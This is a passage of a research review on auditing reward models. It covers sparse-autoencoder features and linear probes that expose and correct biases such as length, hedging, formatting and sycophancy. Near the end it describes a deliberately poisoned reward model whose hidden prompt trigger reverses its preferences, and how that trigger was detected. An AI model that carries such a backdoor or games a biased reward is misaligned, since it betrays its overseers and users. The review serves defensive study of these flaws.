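Ablating the features rarely made the rewards for favoured and disfavoured responses equal, as it would if the features fully accounted for the preference. For URLs, a gap remained after the five most important features were ablated. For repeated text, Riggs found a second relevant feature, active on the punctuation after a repeat. Ablating both features equalised the rewards for three of the four responses in one test, but an average difference remained across several prompts, even after Riggs ablated the next few features too. For "Thank you. No problem!", the ablation removed the whole bonus from one wording of the answer and only part of it from another. Ablating three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" lowered the reward, but it stayed above the reward for the plain answer.

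These experiments can't distinguish between several possible reasons. The rest of the preference may come from features that the gradient estimate missed, from another layer, or from the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The test responses may also differ in some other way. For example, Riggs noticed that responses with punctuation scored better than those without, which confounded the "I don't know" test.

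Some high-ranking features were active on the names of films and famous people, but Riggs couldn't write responses that exploited them. Riggs later suspected, without testing it, that they belonged to a group of features about items in a list. A high-ranking feature is therefore worth investigating, but it may not reveal a preference that anyone can demonstrate in text.

The search was also narrow, covering just over 1% of the dataset. These were the pairs with the most extreme gaps, so the search could easily have missed a weak but widespread preference. Every test prompt was a single exchange of fewer than 100 tokens. The SAEs were less accurate and harder to interpret on later layers, where a reward model does most of the computation that turns text into a score. The first comment on the post began a dispute over whether someone could have found the same preferences just by reading high-scoring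 responses.

### Tracing the preferences to the data

A reader of the post, nostalgebraist, searched the training data for two of the phrases:

| Phrase | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 pairs | 940 pairs |
| "I don't know" | 165 pairs | 230 pairs |

When only one response had a URL, people rejected that response 83% of the time. Learning this pattern would help a reward model predict people's choices, whatever made those responses bad. The imbalance for "I don't know" is much smaller, at 58%.

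The Bradley-Terry loss allows a rough comparison between the data and the features. If a reward model had no information about two responses except which one contained the phrase, it would minimise its loss with a penalty equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. That penalty is 1.55 for URLs and 0.33 for "I don't know". The feature for "I don't know" lowered one response's reward by 1.23, nearly four times the 0.33 penalty. This is weak evidence, because that response was an extreme case and the feature may also be active on other expressions of ignorance. Still, the data seem to explain the model's penalty for URLs better than its penalty for "I don't know".

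nostalgebraist also suggested looking at the pairs where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, like the 199 in which the preferred response has the URL. The reward model may simply get those pairs wrong. Or other features may outweigh the penalty, in which case the bias would do less harm in realistic responses than it does in Riggs's very short ones.

The bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" probably arose differently. As far as Riggs knew, the assistant never uses that phrase in the dataset, though it does say "My pleasure" after a user has thanked it. The reward model may have extended a sensible preference for polite replies to text unlike anything in its training data. Counting phrases in the data would not reveal such a preference, but training a language model against the reward might well, because the training searches for whatever scores highly, including text that no person would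 write.

Riggs blamed much of this on inconsistent data and an old, fairly weak model. Riggs expected that the reward model behind ChatGPT would not have the same problems.

### Features chosen for safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, replaced Riggs's reading of individual features with a systematic selection. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, then an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through. For each feature, they added up its activity over all preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

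$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

A positive score means the feature is more active in preferred responses. The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. Without it, a feature that was active just once, in a preferred response, would get the maximum score of 1.

GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the team kept only the 32 rated 5. These features had labels like "refusal to provide illegal guidance", "data privacy and protection" and "disrespectful language".

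To test the selection, they gave every training pair a safety score, which compares the preferred response with the rejected one on the per-token activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones. They reversed the human label on the pairs with the highest scores, trained new reward models on the altered data, and measured accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. For comparison, they also reversed labels on randomly chosen pairs and on pairs chosen by the gap in reward.

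| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the labels of pairs selected by safety features lowered safety scores the most and left chat scores intact. Reversing even 0.5% of the data, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Roughly the same number of biased pairs taught a reward model to prefer bold text in the experiments described earlier. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs without an SAE. Reversing the 5% it picked out left safety almost unchanged, at 91.9, and lowered chat to 76.8.

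Deleting pairs with low safety scores had the opposite effect, but a much smaller one. The largest gains came from deleting 4% of the data, which raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger. Deleting random pairs gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so much of the gain may be noise.

These experiments show that the 32 features can identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. Every test involved training a new reward model, so the experiments don't show that the original one uses the features to compute its score. The evidence that it does comes from a single feature related to refusals. Multiplying this feature's activity by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair, the preferred response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94,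 while the rejected response's score did not change.

SAFER found preferences that its builders wanted, and its design makes any other result unlikely because the rating step is meant to discard what Shi and colleagues call "spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety". An auditor looking for biases would want to read the discarded features, which include some that separate preferred from rejected responses for reasons nobody intended.

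### A reward model with adjustable features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, by putting a reward head directly on an SAE's features. Anyone who disagrees with a feature's weight can change it.

The team demonstrated this with safety by finding the feature most strongly associated with preferred responses in a set of safety comparisons, multiplying its weight by a constant, and scoring the responses in RewardBench 2 again. Scores for good responses to safety prompts clearly rose, while scores for all other responses, including bad ones to the same prompts, hardly changed. Setting a feature's weight to zero would similarly remove a bias, if someone had found a feature for that bias.

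None of the ten features that they describe in detail is an obvious candidate, and SARM appears from these features to have learned what it should. The five with negative weights concern crime, violence, offensive language and advice on getting away with it. The five with positive weights have labels like "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations".

The example passages behind the positive labels are less reassuring, because several contain friendly sign-offs. One of the three for "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer any other questions. The examples for "guidance and support" include "Take care!" and another offer of further help, and one for "general advice" ends with "Happy reading!" SARM scores a response from its last token alone, so it is expected to have features that describe endings. But these features may raise the score for a friendly sign-off, which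 a chatbot could add to any response and which people might not want rewarded. Nobody has tested this, though it would be easy to do with pairs of responses that differ only in the last line.

SAFER has a similar case. Shi and colleagues list one feature as unsafe under the heading "harmful or unsafe content", although the explanations beneath it describe text about avoiding harm and showing respect. In one of the example pairs, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response explains how, and the rejected one refuses on the grounds that this isn't a safe or positive activity. The feature may well represent needless moralising, which is reasonable to penalise, but someone who read only the heading would think the model was penalising harmful content.

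SARM is fairly accurate for its size. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model almost twice as large and 84.1 for the current Skywork model. Replacing the SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's directions contain information useful for judging responses.

### How much do the features add?

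A third project raises doubts about how far accuracy can show this. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward model that needed little training, so they used ordinary language models and ready-made SAEs without changing either. They recorded how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected responses, then kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. To score a new response, they computed how far its activation lay along each of the 256 features' directions and fed the results to a small network. They trained only this network, on about 1,000 pairs of responses.

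With Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, SparseRM chose the right response in over 90% of test pairs on two safety datasets and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The team then changed what the small network received:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
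| Activities of SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones on every dataset. This is not very surprising, because a few hundred random measurements of an activation preserve much of its information, and the small network can learn to recombine them. Using the whole activation worked slightly better than using the selected directions. SparseRM's high accuracy is therefore mostly evidence that the language model's activations already separate good answers from bad ones, and only weak evidence that the chosen features explain the accuracy.

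Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust because they hold up better on text the language model writes itself. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a chatbot, the chatbot scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF with the selected directions and 78.7 with the whole activation. That 1.2-point difference is about one standard error with 1,000 test questions, and the differences on the other two datasets were smaller.

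SparseRM says little about what its features mean. For TruthfulQA, it lists four as relevant to correctness: concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking, and remarks that something is wrong. It presents these as signs that the model can judge whether a statement is true. But true answers to questions about misconceptions often contradict the question, so a reward model could do well on this dataset just by favouring answers that disagree. The test data could not expose such a spurious preference, because they come from the same source as the training data. SparseRM recovered wanted preferences for safety and truthfulness, and it discovered no unwanted ones.

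### Starting from a known bias

Other studies use SAE features to examine known biases. Beigi and colleagues, whose scorecard splits the reward at the last layer, need 100 to 500 examples of a fault before they can flag any features. They therefore can't find a fault that nobody has noticed, but they can break a known one into parts. For a preference for long responses, they flagged 22 features and sorted them by GPT-4o's descriptions: eight for wordy elaboration, six for repetition, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. For a preference for excessive refusals, they flagged 19, divided among stock refusals, deferential hedging and appeals to safety. A developer who learns that the reward model favors unnecessary caveats can look for them in the training data, whereas a simple penalty on length would also shorten answers that need to be long. *Preference Instability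 in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAE features to detect when a reward model's preferences are unstable.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder features to correct a reward model's scores. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, the markup that produces bold type, headings and lists, each paired with a copy that had the same words but no markup. To find features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, they divided each feature's average difference in activation by the spread of that difference across the pairs, and kept the ten features with the highest values. To score a response, they set these ten features to zero and ran the rest of the model as usual.

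They tested this on six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs, where formatting favours the right answer, as expected when a model relies less on formatting. On pairs with equal formatting it fell by only 1.0 point, so the models judged content nearly as well as before. They were still biased towards better formatting. The Skywork model, for example, went from 47.3% to 56.5% on hard pairs but still got 83.9% of the easy ones right.

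Sun and colleagues conclude that an SAE is necessary for this because a simpler method failed. They averaged the difference between formatted and plain activations and subtracted that average from every text's activations. The Skywork model's accuracy rose to 81.5% on hard pairs but fell to 20.8% on easy ones, so it now favoured plain text. Its accuracy on pairs with equal formatting fell to 54.0%. But this method is crude because it subtracts the same full-sized vector from every text, plain or formatted, whereas a projection removes only as much as each text has along the direction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-made probe could work.

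One feature in the study activates on the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. GPT-4o-mini described it as representing sections that highlight key features of items or concepts. An auditor who relied on that description would probably have taken the feature for a sign of well-organised content and not investigated further. The matched pairs made it obvious what the feature responds to, but only because the team already suspected formatting.

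The ready-made SAEs in this study were trained on the original Llama model, before reward training. They rebuilt the reward models' activations well in the first ten of 32 layers and badly after that, presumably because reward training changes the later layers most. This hardly mattered for formatting, since most of the relevant features were in layers 1 to 3, where the model recognises asterisks and list markers. But a model can recognise an attribute without rewarding it. Sun and colleagues took features they had found in the Skywork model and removed them from a different reward model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, a far larger drop than with features selected for Tulu itself. In the related Skywork model that Nadaf examined, the preferred response gained half of its lead only in the last tenth of the layers. To see how a reward model arrives at a preference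 there, an auditor would have to train an SAE on that model's own late activations, where Riggs and Brinkmann's SAEs also performed worst.

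## What have linear probes shown about reward model biases?

An auditor can build a linear probe directly from the final hidden state, so probes can be used in late layers, where SAEs do worst. Fein and colleagues used such probes to test and correct suspected biases in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series: the Llama-based model that most audits examine ("Skywork-Llama" below) and two models built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a much weaker language model.

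Most of the tests use questions with known answers, from school maths to general knowledge. They don't need a judge, because scoring a wrong answer above a right one is a mistake regardless of style preferences. However, the results may not carry over to open-ended writing.

### Length

A Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with both kinds averaging under 200 words. It then expanded each correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model that scores only for correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The probe is the average difference between the long and short correct solutions.

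| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long one wins after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual length bias in favour of longer answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones in this test, and its apparent skill with long solutions disappears once the length direction is removed. The four newer models penalise verbosity, and too often score a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suspect that the models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data against length bias.

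Nulling closed most of the gap in three of the newer models and left accuracy on short solutions almost unchanged. In Skywork-Llama, though, the gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant. Nulling equalises the average reward of long and short solutions, but which solution scores higher also depends on how widely the rewards vary around that average. This may be why a gap remained.

On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, nulling the same probe cut the correlation between DeBERTa's reward and response length from 0.611 to 0.067. For the newer models, the correlation was already positive (0.267 for Skywork-Llama) and rose slightly after nulling. So the models that penalise padding in maths solutions still tend to score longer responses higher elsewhere, perhaps because longer responses there are often better.

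Those correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas training and selection compare only responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues themselves raise this objection to an earlier correction, which fits a curve to reward and length across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, that correction cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.116 in size, slightly worse than with no correction. Nulling reduced the within-prompt figure from 0.10 to 0.04. This used a new probe, built from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 requests. Those responses differ in content as well as length, so this probe isolates length less well than the one for maths.

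The team then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. On maths, correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, after an adjustment for length, the responses chosen by four corrected models beat those chosen by the uncorrected versions slightly more than half the time. The corrected Ai2 model won only 46.2% of its comparisons.

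### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct one at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest. Most people would probably accept this ordering, but all five models depart from it. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer made it lose to a plain wrong answer much more often, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After nulling, the drop was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model.

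Nulling also revealed a sensible preference for hedging when uncertain, which the large penalty on hedging had hidden. The team compared plain and hedged versions of the same correct answer, separating questions the reward model got right from those it got wrong. Before nulling, Skywork-Llama preferred the plain version at least 87% of the time in both groups. Afterwards, on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, it preferred the plain version 74.3% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.1% when it hadn't. The drawback is that, across the four datasets, Skywork-Llama now favours needless hedging on a quarter to two fifths of the questions it gets right.

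These tests use new questions but the same stock phrase. To see whether the probe recognises other kinds of hedging, the team looked for RewardBench 2 examples where nulling changed which response a model preferred, and found 257 across the models. The newly preferred responses did express more uncertainty, but the difference was modest. GPT-5.1 rated them 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the responses preferred before nulling.

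In a related test, the team appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it answered correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386. In Skywork-Llama, it cut the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, because that model's preference for confidence was already partly justified. Removing half of each direction from Skywork-Llama left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353. A developer would therefore need labelled answers to choose how much of each direction to remove, and the right amount for one model would damage another.

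### Position in a list

A reward model scores one response at a time, so position here means the chosen option's place in the question's list. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. They report a range of 2 to 28%, although the variation was below 2 points for two of the Skywork models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When questions instead named the options in a sentence, DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the four newer models tended to favour the first.

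Nulling reduced DeBERTa's variation on multiple-choice maths from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but it did not reduce Skywork-Llama's variation in the multiple-choice format (7.6 before, 7.7 after). With the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama's accuracy on maths was 24.3 points higher for one end of the list than the other, and nulling reduced this gap only to 19.1 points.

### What the corrections cost

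The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any correction to 69.3% after the combined correction. A statistical test confirmed that the loss was smaller than 5 points, but that margin is generous, since it equals the whole spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The Ai2 model lost 1.9 points. Skywork-Llama fell from 89.4% to 88.9% under the team's own scoring, which gives higher figures than the leaderboard. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose because its average rewards for good and bad responses were nearly equal, at 0.514 and 0.509.

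Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, and the corrections changed the size of the rewards far more than their order. Nulling the hedging probe shrank Skywork-Llama's average reward gap between good and bad responses from 20.22 to 5.23. Roughly three quarters of the gap lay along a direction computed from one stock phrase, so the probe must capture much more than hedging. It probably overlaps with the model's representation of a good, assured answer, and other directions carry enough of the same information to preserve the ranking.

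The change in the size of reward differences matters because training also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Dividing every reward difference by four has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by four. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different chatbots. A developer who nulls a probe would therefore need to rescale the reward or adjust the penalty.

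### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, meaning that removing one direction (or a small set of directions, for multiple-choice position) corrects much of the bias. They call sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models "high-complexity" biases, which they say are harder to correct this way.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added "I think the answer is…" to questions that the reward model had already answered correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time, with Skywork-Llama at 31%. Correct suggestions also reduced accuracy. With the right answer in the prompt, Skywork-Llama answered 89% of these questions correctly, down from 100% without it.

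The probe separates responses that agree with the user from responses that don't. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets, before and after nulling. The last column covers questions the reward model got wrong on its own, where a correct suggestion could help.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Accepts help from a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
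| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Ai2 | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement because nulling reduces both. It subtracts an amount that depends only on how far a response lies along the probe, and "The answer is 12" after a user has suggested 12 is agreement whether or not 12 is right. Without the agreement bonus, the reward depends more on how the model scores the answer itself, and that score was wrong on every question in the last column. The user's suggestion was useful evidence on those questions, but a reward model can't use only the good suggestions if it can't distinguish them from the bad ones.

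### Preference for a model's style

For the style test, the team took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. They then asked how predictable each response was to each of ten language models, compared with the others in the panel. A response that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds unusually predictable, for example, is written in something like that model's style. The measure for model $m$ is

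$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \text{median}_{p \neq m}\; s_p(y \mid x),$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability that $m$ assigns to the response, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the predictability that all the models share.

Rewards correlated with this measure in all five reward models. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1 in absolute value) but stronger for some styles. Skywork-Llama's reward had a correlation of 0.25 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.21 with that of the smaller Llama 2 chat model. Correlations of this size account for around 5% of the variation in reward ranks.

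This preference may not be spurious. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest correlation for every reward model, including DeBERTa, and it is a better model than Llama 2, so responses that resemble its writing may be better. The correlations persisted when the team varied the panel and the normalisation, but neither change controls for response quality. Comparing responses with the same content in two models' styles would be a more direct test.

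### Is the split about directions?

As further evidence for the split, Fein and colleagues ran the classifier check described above for length on every bias. Removing one direction reduced separation for hedging from 0.81–1.00 to 0.52–0.56, close to chance. For style, separation fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, so removing one direction eliminated most of it, as with the supposedly simple biases. Separation for position started at only 0.64 in Skywork-Llama, below that model's figure for style. These numbers don't put position and style in different classes, and the team gives no results for rewards after nulling a style direction.

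For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a user who was right from agreeing with one who was wrong. It mostly failed, with scores from 0.49 to 0.77, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement look alike at the final layer. Agreement itself may well be a simple direction, but the difficulty is that people want it rewarded only in some cases.

The same is true of hedging, which people want when an answer is doubtful. Nulling worked better for hedging because the rest of the activation still distinguished questions the reward model got right from those it got wrong. It may therefore help to ask, before nulling a direction, what the reward model would use in its place.

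### Three other ways to edit a reward model

Three more projects correct biases by editing a reward model's internals without retraining it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, present CIRM, which suppresses individual neurons. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward head using pairs the reward model got wrong. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepare a set of edits to the reward head and choose among them for each new dataset.

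| Method | Part edited | Data used | Biases named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | Up to 1.7% of neurons | 500 benchmark examples | Five, all countable by a program |
| HARVE | Reward head | 157 pairs of good and flawed answers | Three or four per model, from eight patterns |
| BIASREDUCER | Reward head | About 54,000 preference pairs, plus rewrites | Seven, with automatic selection among them |

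#### CIRM

A neuron here is a single coordinate of a vector inside a layer. CIRM's five attributes are length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words copied from the prompt. For each attribute, Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons whose activity at the last token correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with its measured amount. When the model scores a new response, they replace these neurons' activities with their median values, so the neurons no longer distinguish between responses. Most of these neurons are in early layers, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding for formatting features.

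The effects on the reward models were small. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. FsfairX, the model described earlier that strongly prefers bold text, fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

The results look better after training. The team had each reward model label responses and trained Llama-3-8B on the labels with DPO. With labels from the edited GRM, the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% it reached with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With labels from the edited FsfairX, it rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. A weaker preference for bold text doesn't explain the FsfairX improvement, because the share of FsfairX's preferred responses with more bold text than the rejected response went from 67.1% to 68.3% after the edit.

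CIRM can handle only attributes that somebody has named and can count. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method may also reduce biases they hadn't named, because a chatbot trained with it used fewer unnecessary lists. Their example, an answer to "Who is Larry Page?", still contains two lists.

#### HARVE

HARVE comes with RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs covering 13 ways a flawed answer can look good. Eight concern law and compliance, such as invented sources, a missing part of a legal test, or a conclusion slanted towards what the user hopes to hear. Lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini introduced one flaw into each while keeping the length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The other five patterns come from an existing benchmark. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but each did much worse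 on some patterns. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored a legal answer with proper caveats above a version without them only 21% of the time.

Skywork-Qwen-0.6B seems to penalise "I'm not entirely sure" much more than ordinary legal caution. On questions it got right, it preferred Fein and colleagues' plain answers to ones hedged with that phrase at least 97% of the time. On RewardHackBench, however, it preferred legal answers that kept words like "likely" and "generally" 71% of the time. A probe built only from "I'm not entirely sure" may therefore be a poor guide to hedging in general.

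To correct a model, Liu, Bo and colleagues pick its three or four worst legal patterns and keep only the training pairs where it preferred the flawed answer. For each pattern, they average the difference in activation between flawed and good answers, then remove the resulting directions from the reward head, usually overshooting somewhat. They report average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns and 2.4 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Their results for individual models average higher, at 24.0 and 5.3 points, and nearly half of the total RM-Bench gain comes from one model, RM-Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, improved the targeted patterns much less. Performance on the other patterns rose by about 1 point on average and fell slightly in three models.

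These gains are impressive for directions computed from about nine pairs each, and sometimes only three. The team argues that keeping only the pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher isolates what the model wrongly rewards. The improvement on new pairs supports this better than the team's other evidence, a rise from −0.05 to 0.24 in the average alignment between the directions and the reward head. The selection guarantees a positive alignment, because the difference in activation for each selected pair must have a positive component along the head.

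HARVE needs pairs that illustrate each flaw, so somebody has to name the flaw before the method can correct it.

#### BIASREDUCER

Liu, Miao and colleagues object that earlier editing methods require someone to specify the bias in advance. Their own method starts from a list of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a network like an SAE on differences between the activations of preferred and rejected responses, but reserve one coordinate for each attribute and use measurements and rewritten responses to make the coordinate track it. They then derive a direction from each coordinate and remove it from the reward head, at a strength that reduces accuracy on held-out data only slightly.

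For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the reward varies with each one and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step needs no preference labels, so it is convenient for a developer with new prompts but no annotators. But a strong relationship between reward and length doesn't show that the relationship is unwanted, and the method can't select an attribute outside its list.

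Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The 18-point gain is less informative than it looks because Arena-StyleConflict can't detect overcorrection. It contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

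When the team edited the reward head along the network's own decoder directions, a single edit gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points, while directions computed from how activations vary with the attribute gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. An SAE trained without the extra supervision also tracked the attributes less well, with an average correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.55. It was trained on only about 54,000 pairs, so a large SAE might do better. Still, labelled examples seem worth using for attributes that someone can already name.

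### Training against a corrected reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, using RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers trained with the edited reward slightly higher for quality. A Llama chatbot's answers also grew less with the edited reward, with no difference in quality. HARVE has not been tested by training a chatbot.

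Correcting one bias can also create problems elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Skywork-Llama's reward minus a penalty for each token. At the highest penalty, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, both stayed at their starting levels. The team attributes this to the chatbot shifting toward other traits that the reward model scores highly, such as sounding sure, once length no longer raised the reward. The rise in confidence is small, so most of the added overconfidence comes from the loss of accuracy, which sounding sure doesn't by itself explain.

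That experiment used a length penalty rather than a probe. The closest evidence on nulling comes from the test in which reward models chose among 64 responses. Lamparth and colleagues count four of the five corrected models as improved in that test. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses, including benchmark accuracy, can show whether a bias is gone or whether training will replace it with another. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, including nulling, came with the measurements needed to tell, which are the changes in the trained chatbot's true quality and in its other suspect attributes.

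## How far can a feature or probe signal be trusted?

SAE features look most useful in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which studies small changes in wording that reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses. The study took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking reversed, either by paraphrasing both responses or by adding a favourable remark to the worse response and an unfavourable one to the better. The four reward models included Skywork-Llama and a model deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger in the prompt reverses its preferences.

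The team then trained a small neural network to distinguish altered pairs from the originals. Its input was either the raw activations from layer 12 or the activations of 16,384 SAE features at that layer. In both cases, they averaged over the tokens of each response and took the absolute difference between the two averages, element by element. The table shows the network's accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and on TruthfulQA. Guessing would give about 50%.

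| Reward model and alteration | Harmlessness, raw | Harmlessness, SAE | TruthfulQA, raw | TruthfulQA, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% | 68.1% | 85.3% |
| Skywork-Llama, added remarks | 68.9% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned model, paraphrase | 51.4% | 92.7% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Poisoned model, hidden trigger | 54.3% | 92.7% | 88.7% | 99.3% |

On the harmlessness pairs, paraphrases were easy to detect in the SAE features but almost undetectable in the raw activations. On TruthfulQA the gap was smaller, and added remarks were easy to detect in both.

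The comparison may be unfair to the raw activations. An SAE encodes each token before the averaging, so a feature that is active on one informative word still shows up in the average, whereas averaging raw activations can blur the same information. One of the study's extra baselines, which also used raw activations, was right about only 34.5% of the trigger pairs, far worse than guessing. This could happen if the test set included some altered pairs whose nearly identical originals were in the training set with the opposite label, which would make the raw figures too low.

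The network may have learned to recognise rewritten text, whether or not the rewriting changed the ranking. Paraphrasing reversed only 41% of the harmlessness pairs that Skywork-Llama had ranked correctly, and the network was given only the originals and the successful alterations. When Claude did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With a new set of remarks, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The SAE features still did much better than raw activations in both tests, so the network had learned something beyond GPT-4o's style. But someone first had to supply altered examples, so this is more a way to confirm a suspected weakness than to discover a new one.

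### Suppressing the features

To correct the rankings, the team found the 200 SAE features whose activity rose most in altered text and suppressed them. As a control, they suppressed 200 random features in the poisoned model. These are the shares of reversed harmlessness rankings that each version put right:

| Features suppressed | Paraphrase | Added remarks | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
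| 200 random | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

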